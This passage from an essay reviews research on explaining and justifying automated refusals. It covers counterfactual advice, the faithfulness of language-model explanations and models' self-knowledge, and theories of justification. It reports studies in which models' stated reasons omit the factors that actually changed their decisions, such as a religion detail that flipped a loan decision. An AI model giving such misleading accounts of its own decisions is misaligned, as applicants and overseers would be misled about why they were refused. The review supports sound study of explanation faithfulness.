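Arunkumar therefore also had a language model list the specific changes that each explanation recommended, and ran the rules on a file with exactly those changes. When the three small models had to say what the person should change, 25% to 34% of their explanations were recourse-valid, but their advice worked as written in only 17% to 21% of cases. When 13 models, two of them commercial, wrote directly to the person, 37% to 95% of the explanations were recourse-valid, but the advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases. The gap is partly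 because many explanations give reasons but recommend no specific change. A reader might work out the right change from the reasons, but the institution can't count on that.

These figures come from simplified rules. Each fact has only a few possible values, and the SNAP rules cover only people who live alone. Arunkumar also sampled evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so the results don't show how many real applicants have several reasons against them. Language models extracted the facts from the explanations. A person labelled 200 explanations and reached the same verdict on recourse validity in 95% of them, but nobody checked the lists of recommended changes by hand.

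No affected people read the explanations either. Arunkumar used six language models in their place and asked them which facts they would change. The models chose facts that dealt with every reason in 1% to 4% of trials after reading one correct reason, and in 11% to 96% after reading all of them. People might do better, for instance by asking the agency whether there were other reasons.

### When the model made the decision itself

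When a language model turns someone down on its own judgement, there is no set of rules from which a program could compute the reasons. But we can ask the model what would have changed its decision, and its answer is easy to test.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers are *valid*, meaning that the model decides differently on the changed facts, and *minimal*, meaning that no smaller change would have been enough. The researchers gave seven models three simple tasks: predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house costs over $1.5 million from its size and rooms, and whether a patient has heart disease from four facts. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could record the model's decision on every one. They then asked the model to revise each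 input so that its decision would change, and looked up its recorded decision on the revised version. They could also find the smallest change that would have worked.

The models did badly in opposite ways depending on the prompt. These are the results for OpenAI's o3. "Excess" is how far, on average, its successful changes went beyond what was necessary, as a share of the largest possible change.

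| Task | Any change: valid | Any change: excess | Smallest change: valid | Smallest change: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 16% | 50% | 2% |
| House price | 100% | 42% | 40% | 1% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 50% | 32% | 2% |

When o3 could make any change, it often went to extremes. Asked to revise a house so that it would cost over $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That is like telling a refused borrower to earn a million dollars a year. When o3 had to make the smallest sufficient change, it usually changed too little, and a borrower who followed such advice would be refused again. Across all seven models, the smallest-change prompt produced valid answers in 10% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and the task, and the exact smallest change in 15% on average.

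Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Inconsistent decisions did not explain the failures of Llama 3.3 70B, the model they checked. When they reworded the income task 50 times, 91% of the model's failed changes failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, since o3 always identified the nearest of four examples. When the researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, they found that it never tried to predict its own decision on the revised facts and instead reasoned as though some other system would decide. Instructing it to predict its own decisions raised validity only from 21% to 23%. They suggest that ordinary training does not reward models for learning how they would behave in a separate conversation.

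In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had already tested models of different families and sizes on several datasets. The models sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual, and when they did produce one, their decision on the changed input often didn't match it. Mayne and colleagues cite this work as a reason to test each change in a new conversation, because the first decision can otherwise bias the second.

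### Do larger models give better advice about their own decisions?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, and no benefit from extra reasoning. But Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) more recently found that larger models did better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, they asked ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. Each doubling in size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in how often the edit changed the classification.

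Much of the difference between the two results probably comes from the range of model sizes tested. On film reviews, the Qwen models' edits worked 17% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 65% at 7 billion and 92% at 32 billion, but only 94% at 72 billion. The Llama models barely improved between 8 and 70 billion, from 80% to 82%. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion parameters, so all of their models may already have been above the sizes at which the success rate rises fastest.

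The studies also measured different things. Kalyvas and colleagues counted an edit as small if it left most of the text as it was. A model that replaces "dull" with "engaging" has changed one word, but it may have gone far past the point where its verdict would change. Mayne and colleagues measured how far past that point a change went, and their models also did well when any successful change counted. Larger models seem better at finding a change that works, while finding the point at which a decision changes remains hard. Film reviews are also an easy subject, because everyone knows which words express approval, whereas the age at which a particular model starts to predict a high income is not common knowledge.

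Arunkumar's results fit this account. Stronger models and extra reasoning helped there, but the models were explaining rules they could read in the prompt. A model that explains its own decision has to predict its own behaviour, and it has less information to reason from.

The models in these experiments are fairly old, and nobody appears to have repeated the minimal-change test on the strongest current ones. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from models including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. The models read 100 invented client profiles of 18 facts each, chose one of 13 financial advisers for each client, and named the three facts that had most influenced the choice. The researchers then replaced one fact at a time with a very different value and asked again. In about 58% of responses, some fact the model had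 not named changed the choice more often than one of the three it had named.

More reasoning helped somewhat. Pawar and colleagues also hid all the facts but one, to see which facts reproduced the original choice on their own. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger fact in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% with the most reasoning. Newer models' explanations therefore partly reflect what drives their decisions, but not enough for an institution to send out their advice without testing it.

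### A test procedure for advice

The test is much the same whether rules or a language model made the decision:

1. List every change that the notice recommends, as a fact and a new value. If it recommends none, record that.
2. Reject any change to the request itself or to a fact that the person can't change, and any change that would only game the system.
3. Apply the remaining changes to a copy of the person's file. Update facts that depend on them, but leave the rest alone. A family that sells its home, for example, receives money that may push its assets back over the limit.
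4. Rerun the decision. If a language model decides, use a new conversation that contains neither the first decision nor the explanation, and repeat it several times in case the answers vary.
5. If the advice works, try smaller changes to see whether it demands too much.
6. Record the changes, the version of the decision function and every result.

The invented lender's applicant, who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has one credit card, shows why the fifth step is needed. Advice to increase income to $100,000 passes the first four steps, because it brings the score to 20 − 3 + 1 = 18 and approval requires only 10. But half that raise would bring the score to 13, and a quarter would bring it to 10.5, so the recommended raise is at least four times as large as necessary. Advice to repay $7,000 is reasonable, because it brings the score to 10.1, while repaying half as much would bring it to only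 9.05.

When fixed rules decide, the institution can also compute recourse validity, and the two results together show what went wrong.

| Could some change to the cited reasons work? | Does the advice work as written? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None, unless the advice demands too much |
| Yes | No | The notice has the right facts but recommends the wrong values, or none |
| No | No | The notice leaves out at least one reason |
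| No | Yes | The advice includes a fact that the notice doesn't give as a reason |

Arunkumar found 83 cases like those in the last row. In these cases, the person would get what they asked for without learning the full reasons for the refusal.

If the advice fails, the institution can return the result to the model and ask for another attempt. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) tested this approach on texts that a separate, smaller model had classified. A language model edited each text to change its classification, and the classifier ran again. If the classification stayed the same, the language model got feedback and tried again. On news articles, Llama 3.3 70B's edits changed the classification 42% of the time after a simple one-off request and 90% of the time after several rounds of its own written feedback. It was important to stop at the first success, because further editing sometimes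 undid it.

People can benefit from a choice of changes, so an institution may want to keep looking for different ones after finding one that works. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) has a language model propose several changes at a time to a refused applicant's file. A program discards any that break the constraints, such as a change to a fact the applicant can't alter, and runs the decision model on the rest. The next prompt includes recent successes and failures, but the method returns only changes the decision model has approved.

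Before using an agent, the institution should run the test on a sample of past refusals and report the results separately by number of reasons, since a good average can hide failures in the most complicated cases. The sample should also include people who can do nothing to reverse the decision, which is common under benefit rules. When Arunkumar ruled out changes to facts such as citizenship, 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons offered no recourse, depending on the programme. In such cases, the agent passes only if its answer is that no change within the person's control would reverse the decision. Arunkumar didn't measure whether models give this answer.

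## Describing accurately how the decision was made

A language model that decides on its own judgement has no rulebook to report, but its decision still depends on some facts in the application and not on others. An accurate explanation has to be right about which facts would have changed the decision. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses "explanation" in this sense, to mean a claim about a model's behaviour that experiments can test.

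Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model, and the model refuses the applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000. The explanation "Your debt was too high for your income" is accurate if the model would have treated the application differently with less debt or more income.

### Why fluent reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out factors that affected the decision. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this by having seven models act as loan officers, recruiters and admissions officers, and giving them pairs of applications that differed in one respect. They looked for differences that changed decisions but that the models rarely cited as reasons.

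Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it called the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

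As with Sam's loan refusal, either response looks reasonable on its own. The ratio was real, and a careful loan officer could have approved or refused the loan.

Most effects Arcuschin and colleagues found were between 2 and 6 points, so the stated reasons may well have been adequate in most cases. The gender and race effects favoured women and minority applicants, though the researchers warn that other details in the applications may have influenced the direction. Some hidden factors had nothing to do with protected groups. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, approved loans 4.4 points more often when the application had a formal tone.

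A model's reasoning can also misstate the cause of a trivial choice. Karvonen and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

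### Testing an explanation by prediction

To measure counterfactual simulatability, a tester shows an observer the original application and the decision, and asks them to predict the model's decision on several altered versions. The observer makes these predictions with and without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

Suppose the lender's model gives this explanation: "Your debt is too high for your income. More years in your job or owning a home would not have made up for it." The lender runs the model on ten altered applications and asks an observer to predict the results.

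| Altered applications | Model's decisions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with different debt, income or number of cards | 3 approved, 3 refused | 6 | 6 |
| One with more years in the job, one with a home | Both refused | 0 | 2 |
| One in more formal English, one from another neighbourhood | Both approved | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

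The explanation raised the observer's accuracy from 60% to 80%. An observer who starts at 90% has less room to improve, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The lender's explanation scores (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so it removed half of the observer's errors. A score of zero means that an explanation didn't help, and a negative score means that it made predictions worse.

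A score of 50% would be excellent by current standards. But the explanation omits that the model would have approved an application with the same finances if it had been written in more formal English or had come from another neighbourhood. These facts are the most likely to give the applicant grounds for complaint. The score reflects such omissions only if the tester includes altered cases that reveal them. If the lender had left out the last two applications, the explanation would have scored 100%.

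*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports this score for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained their answers. The altered cases were other profiles from the same data that differed from the originals in at most two facts, which avoided unrealistic combinations such as medically impossible patients. The researchers collected 7,000 pairs of original and altered cases from seven datasets and used five language models as observers.

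The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Chance accounts for a small part of the shortfall, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Gemma 3 27B's explanations scored 35%, while an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have scored 91%.

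Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the questions about income, explanations misled observers more often when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. The researchers conclude that the models mostly struggled to put complicated judgements into words, and were not hiding social bias. This conclusion is compatible with the loan results, because a factor that changes four decisions in a hundred would barely affect an average over thousands of cases.

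### What people learn from explanations

The observers in that study were language models, which may not read explanations as people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both language models and people. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, like whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. Twenty-eight people then predicted its answers to altered questions, first without the explanation and then with it.

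Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In a larger set of tests, explanations improved the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. When people and a language model had the same set of answers to predict, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time.

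People were better at predicting the model's answer to a new question when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to that question. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that persuades people without helping them predict the answer.

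The study was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the participants became much more confident while learning very little. This is a concern for anyone who writes refusals, because an applicant who feels sure they understand a decision has less reason to ask for a review.

Language models used as observers have a different weakness. They can predict an answer without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test cases balanced so that half of those outputs were wrong. An observer who always chose the correct category would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time, yet on several datasets the language models matched it over 70% of the time when they knew only the task and the category names. Adding explanations changed few predictions. The language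 models appeared to be solving the task themselves and happened to make many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

A small gain can therefore mean that the explanation was poor or that the observer ignored it. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors and using several observers. A lender could likewise include more cases where the model's decision would surprise a loan officer. It should also test some explanations on people like its applicants.

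### Finding causes by editing the prompt

Researchers can also investigate a model's behaviour without relying on its own account. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE, in which one language model experiments on another:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
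3. An investigating agent edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually runs 5 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge model rates how well the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a piece of code that produces a random whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers it gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although neither was a limit. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Removing the surrounding code instead didn't help, and adding a comment that explained what the inputs did helped only slightly.

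An investigation cost about $1 to $2. That is trivial for a mortgage refusal but expensive for a service that turns down millions of requests. Such a service might investigate only a sample and any decisions that people challenge. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the agent's explanations may be partly wrong or miss important causes, so they rely only on the measured effect of each edit when they evaluate other methods.

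They used these measurements to test three tools for reading a model's internal activity. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about that activity, a *natural-language autoencoder* describes it in words, and a *sparse autoencoder* breaks it into features with short labels. A predicting agent read a conversation and a claim that a given edit would substantially change the model's behaviour, then estimated how likely the claim was true. The agent did this with and without each tool.

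The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is how often the agent rated the true claim higher in a random pair of one true and one false claim, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the agent could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.9% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| With activation oracle | 81.0% | 78.4% | 81.0% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 81.2% | 65.4% | 80.8% |
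| With sparse autoencoder | 80.9% | 74.6% | 81.2% |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The causal link appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The autoencoder's output could also mislead. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user had not named a streamer. Gemma copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predicting agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity.

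Tools like these have helped researchers find behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Ordinary behaviour seems harder to explain, because its cause is usually a detail of the prompt rather than an out-of-place idea that stands out in the model's activity. The agents could read this activity but not alter it, and nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do. For now, a lender that wants to know whether debt caused a refusal will learn more by changing the debt figure and running the model again.

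### How well a model knows itself

People know when they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. This knowledge of one's own states, which other people can't get in the same way, is called *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to introduce the question of whether language models have anything similar. If they do, a model's explanation of its decision deserves more weight than an outsider's.

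*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that observers predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from those of a model from another family that had given the same answer. This held for all five families tested. Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned about itself and, separately, about the other from the same number of examples. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

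| | Test with explanations | Test with trained predictors |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Explain its answer in words | Predict whether an edit would change its behaviour |
| What the outsider knew | The question and the answer | Thousands of examples of the model's behaviour |
| Subject | Judgements about short profiles | Unexpected behaviour, mostly in real conversations |
| Models | The three best from each of five families | Two small open models |
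| Advantage of the model itself | 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain | None found |

The two results can both be right if a model starts with slightly more information about itself than another model has, and the other model catches up after seeing enough of the first one's behaviour. Even in the favourable test, the advantage was small. It was largest for the GPT-5 models, whose own explanations had a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for explanations from other models. Any capable model that saw the question and the answer could therefore supply most of what made an explanation useful.

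Whether a model's explanation helps also depends on what it is explaining. When Karvonen and colleagues gave observers a model's own explanation of its unexpected behaviour, the observers' predictions did not improve. The researchers suggest that explaining the classification of a tidy profile may be easier than explaining a strange answer in a long conversation. A loan application with fixed fields resembles the profiles, while a chatbot's refusal of an unusual request is more like the conversations.

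Stronger models make simple mistakes about themselves too. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a maths problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly. The statement changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini's in all 10. When asked separately whether the addition would change their answer, both models answered no. Zeng and colleagues also found that a more capable model could sometimes predict another model's behaviour better than that model could.

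Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had seemed to report their own internal states. In some, a simple classifier did as well as the models using only the input text, so the models might not have needed information about their internal states. In another, models had seemed to notice when researchers altered their internal activity. But when Singh and colleagues repeated that experiment with open models, these often reported tampering when only the prompt had changed.

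Some stronger evidence points the other way. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes models trained on fixed examples to explain their own behaviour. As training changed the models' behaviour, their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the examples did, which is hard to explain if the models had only memorised the examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. An institution can therefore use a model's account of its own decision to generate hypotheses, but shouldn't assume the account is accurate.

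### What an agent can tell the applicant

An agent can make some statements about a decision from the file alone, while others require experiments that only the institution can run. If the invented lender uses a language model to decide, it needs different evidence for each of these:

| Statement to the applicant | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Your application listed $10,000 of debt." | The application |
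| "The model gave your debt as its reason." | The saved response |
| "Without the debt, the model would probably have approved the loan." | Repeated runs with the debt removed |
| "Your debt mattered more than your time in the job." | Repeated runs that change each fact separately, then both |
| "The model does not favour any religion." | Paired runs on many applications |
| "The model was worried about your debt." | No reliable test exists, so the agent should leave it out |

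Suppose the model refuses the original application in 28 of 30 runs, and refuses the same application without the debt in 3 of 30. The agent can then tell the applicant that debt made a large difference. If the model still refuses in 24 of 30 runs without the debt, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the agent should say that it doesn't know whether the debt mattered.

The lender may also find that the model refuses the original application in only 16 of 30 runs. The most accurate explanation is then that the application was borderline and the model might have approved it on another run. No list of reasons would convey this, and an applicant who knew it would have a good argument for a review.

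The agent should also avoid drawing general conclusions from one applicant's results. If a model favours some religions by 3.7 points, changing the religion in a single application usually won't change the result. The agent could truthfully tell that applicant that the change made no difference, but not that the model ignores religion. Evidence of a general bias also doesn't prove that the bias affected this applicant.

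Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause when several reasons are each enough for a refusal, as they were for the family refused public housing. A lender should therefore try changing facts together before it tells anyone that a fact didn't matter. Each edit also has to change only what it is meant to change. A new first name can change an applicant's apparent ethnicity as well as their sex, so the lender could not tell which had affected the decision. After checking the quality of the edits, Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the factors they had planned to test.

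Sometimes the agent can't rerun the model, for example because the institution has retired the version that made the decision or the agent has no access to it. The agent could then write: "I can show you the information the model used and the reason it gave. We have not tested whether that reason decided the outcome." This is less satisfying than a confident account, but it doesn't discourage the applicant from asking for a review. Zeng and colleagues similarly advise people to check a model's reports about itself before acting on them, and warn that an unreliable report can be worse than none.

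### The limits of accuracy

A complete account of a decision is usually too long to help anyone. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could publish brain scans of every member, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority. Zerilli argues that people can often judge a decision from a short explanation if that explanation also predicts what the system would do in other cases.

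Some complicated systems have short explanations. Zerilli mentions a tool for predicting reoffending that used 137 facts about each offender, but researchers could predict its results from age and the number of previous convictions. Other decisions depend about equally on dozens of facts. An explanation that lists only a few of them won't predict the system's behaviour, and few people will read one that lists them all. An agent in this position can say that no small group of facts decided the outcome, and offer the full list to anyone who wants it.

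Zerilli would hold automated explanations to the same standard as human ones, since people's stated reasons may not predict their behaviour very well either. Part of the argument is that the systems Zerilli had in mind were too simple to have hidden motives. This is less reassuring for language models, which write their own explanations and may learn to please the reader. It also seems reasonable to expect more of automated explanations because they are so much easier to check. An institution can rerun a model on an altered application, but it can't do the same with a loan officer who remembers the original.

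When a system relies on proxies, an explanation can predict its outputs well without accurately describing how it reached them. Zerilli describes a system that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well even though the system never used it. Zerilli considers such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it reveals an important pattern. An accurate notice would cite age and criminal history, and an offender who read it might never learn about the connection with race. The institution could report both the facts the system used and the groups those facts affect, as long as it distinguished between them.

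An accurate explanation also cannot correct mistakes made outside the model. If the debt on the applicant's record belongs to someone else, rerunning the model will still show that the debt caused the refusal. The agent should therefore say where each important fact came from and let the applicant check it.

Mistakes in the data used to train a model are harder for one person to spot. Zerilli gives the example of a system that predicts that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively, not because asthma protects them. A hospital that used this system to decide who needed urgent care could accurately tell a patient with asthma that the condition had lowered their predicted risk, and then send them home without the treatment that probably explains the lower risk.

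## Justifying the decision and checking the justification

A hospital can accurately tell asthma patients how its system ranked them for urgent care and still be unable to justify the ranking. A patient who asks why predicted recovery should decide who waits is asking for reasons to use that criterion, which the hospital cannot get by rerunning the model.

A rule can be completely transparent and still have no good justification. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a simple hypothetical algorithm that allocates donated organs by accepted medical criteria, except that patients who drive a red sports car are slightly less likely to get a fair allocation. Anyone can understand this rule, and people who do will trust it less.

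### What a justification has to contain

A full justification states the standard that governs the decision, why that standard is legitimate, which facts meet or fail it, and why competing considerations don't change the result. Suppose the invented lender lends only to people who are at least 80% likely to repay. It could write this to the applicant who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and has one credit card:

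| Part | What the lender writes |
|---|---|
| Standard | "We lend only to people who are at least 80% likely to repay." |
| Legitimacy | "A default damages the borrower's credit record and raises what we have to charge everyone else." |
| Facts | "You earn $50,000 and owe $10,000. In our records, 75% of people with that income and debt repaid a loan like this." |
| Competing considerations | "You have had the same job for six years, but people in your position repaid no more often when they had been in a job that long." |

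The applicant can dispute each part separately. They might say that the debt belongs to someone else, that 80% is too strict, or that the lender overlooked a recent promotion.

The table leaves out credit cards, although the lender's formula gives a point for each one. Someone with the same income and debt but three cards would score 10 and get the loan. Everything in the justification applies to them too, so the lender has to defend counting cards.

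The lender could point to its old records, in which only people with three cards met the 80% standard. But the cards were just a sign that other banks had checked people's finances, and the lender could do that itself. Babic and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the reasoning of John, who donates blood to find out whether he has a contagious disease. A test at his doctor's would tell him without putting anyone else at risk. Counting cards likewise penalises people who never wanted credit, which a direct check of their finances would avoid.

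The defence fails completely once so many applicants have opened cards on the lender's advice that the number of cards has no bearing on repayment. People with three cards then no longer meet the standard either, although the old formula still approves them.

People can defend a standard as legitimate by appealing to a fair process, fair results or both. Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney queue in which 50 White patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, come before 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. If coin flips had produced this order, someone could defend it as neutral. Babic and colleagues think a random process could be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but seems wrong for allocating organs in ordinary circumstances. They doubt that anyone should automate such judgements. An agent that writes refusals should therefore report its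 institution's standard and the institution's reasons for adopting it, and should not make up either.

### Reasons the recipient could accept

In Tajouri and colleagues' March 2026 framework, a justification must also suit its recipient. They draw on Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through argument, and Chaïm Perelman, a legal theorist who held that an argument succeeds by winning over its audience. From Habermas's account of the ways people act, they derive four models of explanation and justification. They apply these to university admissions in France, where students use the national platform Parcoursup to apply for first degrees and another, Monmaster, for master's courses.

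| Model | What a justification appeals to | What happened in France |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Sound scientific methods | Officials offered help with the platform, but applicants wanted advice on which courses to apply for |
| Norm-oriented | Legal or moral rules | Officials said the system was lawful, but applicants thought good students deserved their chosen course |
| Expressive | Values the recipient shares | Officials valued efficient matching, but applicants found the process dehumanising |
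| Communicative | Arguments that both sides can examine | Applicants had little chance to argue their case or hear the real reasons |

Explanation and justification differ most clearly in the norm-oriented model. An explanation states which rules the designers tried to follow, while a justification can cite a rule that played no part in the design, as long as the system complies with it. Tajouri and colleagues note that this can make the justification more convincing, because the institution can choose a rule that more people accept.

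They favour the communicative model, especially when the two sides have conflicting interests, but it takes a lot of time. A single department may get 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, and many departments reply with standard text. A language model could answer every applicant individually, but the exchange would be a genuine discussion only if a good argument could change the decision, or at least lead a person to review it.

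The French case also illustrates what applicants lose when nobody has to give the real reasons. Regulations prohibit universities from selecting master's students by their grades, but one law programme director said this happens in practice. Rejected applicants then see on Monmaster that their level is "satisfactory", while those admitted were rated "excellent". One rejected applicant, who wanted to become a notary and had done internships in the profession, felt that the university had ignored this. She could not tell from the rating whether it had.

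### Justifying the whole system

Explanations of automated decisions mostly describe how a model works. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people also need to know why using the system is right. People readily see intentions in things that seem to act with a purpose, even moving geometric shapes, so they take an automated decision to express the aims of the institution behind it. A list of the facts that influenced the decision doesn't help them judge whether they should accept those aims, or whether to challenge their own result or the whole system.

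Kolářová and Schmude use "justification" to mean a statement of the norms and values behind a system, not a defence of a single output. They recommend that it present several viewpoints, invite disagreement and suit the reader's relationship to the institution. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, until a court stopped it in 2020. One of their sample information sheets presents arguments on both sides of whether a wrong rating could harm people. Another lists the agency's ethical principles, and they suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets those principles in practice. They did not test the sheets on jobseekers.

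Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, an article published in October 2025, goes further and proposes that governments justify whole systems to the public. Pamuk distinguishes five things that an institution could justify:

1. the result in an individual case
2. the decision rule
3. the choice of what the system should optimise
4. how, and how well, the developers trained it to do so
5. its effects on society, including who gains and who loses

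Counterfactual explanations and technical disclosures mostly concern the first two. Pamuk would focus on the other three, because they involve choices that people made and can defend in plain language, even when nobody can understand the patterns inside the model.

When the pandemic led to the cancellation of school-leaving exams, the British government used an algorithm to predict students' grades, partly from their school's past results and their rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. If each student had learned only what would have raised their own grade, they might have thought they should have worked harder. But the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution close to previous years, so the public could connect this aim with the harm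 to state schools. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned, although according to Pamuk the algorithm had broken no law.

Publishing technical information does not necessarily lead to this kind of scrutiny. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. Pamuk argues that officials have never publicly defended the trade-offs in its design.

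Pamuk also objects to relying on advice to individuals. Parents who want to keep their children have little choice but to follow whatever the system recommends, even if that means moving house. The advice helps them get what they want, but it also gives the state more control over their lives.

A justification of the whole system still can't show that it treated one person correctly. For example, it would not have revealed the wrong debt figure in Aisha's mortgage file. The invented lender could publish its standard and the reasons for it once for everyone, but it would owe each applicant the facts and an answer to any competing considerations.

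### Whether justifications persuade people

Kolářová and Schmude also claim that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they agree with the institution's aims. They cite a 2019 project in which Lee and colleagues worked with the people affected to design a system for distributing donated food. Participants chose how much weight to give factors such as income and travel time, and they became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food to someone else. But these participants had helped write the rule, so the project doesn't show that reading a justification would have had the same effect.

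Background information about fairness can slightly change how fair people think a procedure is. In an experiment with about 400 participants, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that telling people that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups lowered their ratings of how fair the hiring procedure was. The information explained only about 1% of the variation in those ratings and had no detectable effect on other judgements of fairness, such as how fair the outcomes were. The participants were judging hiring in general, rather than responding to reasons for their own rejection. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) repeats a warning that studies based only on hypothetical scenarios can miss important features of the social setting.

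None of this shows whether people can tell a sound justification from an unsound one. The refused borrowers in Tominaga and colleagues' experiment rated false explanations as reasonable, which suggests that they might not be able to. Researchers could test this by giving some people a true justification and others an equally fluent one that misstates the standard or a fact, then comparing how fair each group thinks the decision is and how many in each ask for a review. If both groups gave the same fairness ratings, those ratings would measure only persuasion. Until someone runs this experiment, an institution should not treat readers' satisfaction as evidence that its justifications are correct. Kolářová and Schmude warn that a justification can satisfy its reader while hiding discrimination, and conclude that people need descriptive explanations as well.

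### When a justification is a rationalisation

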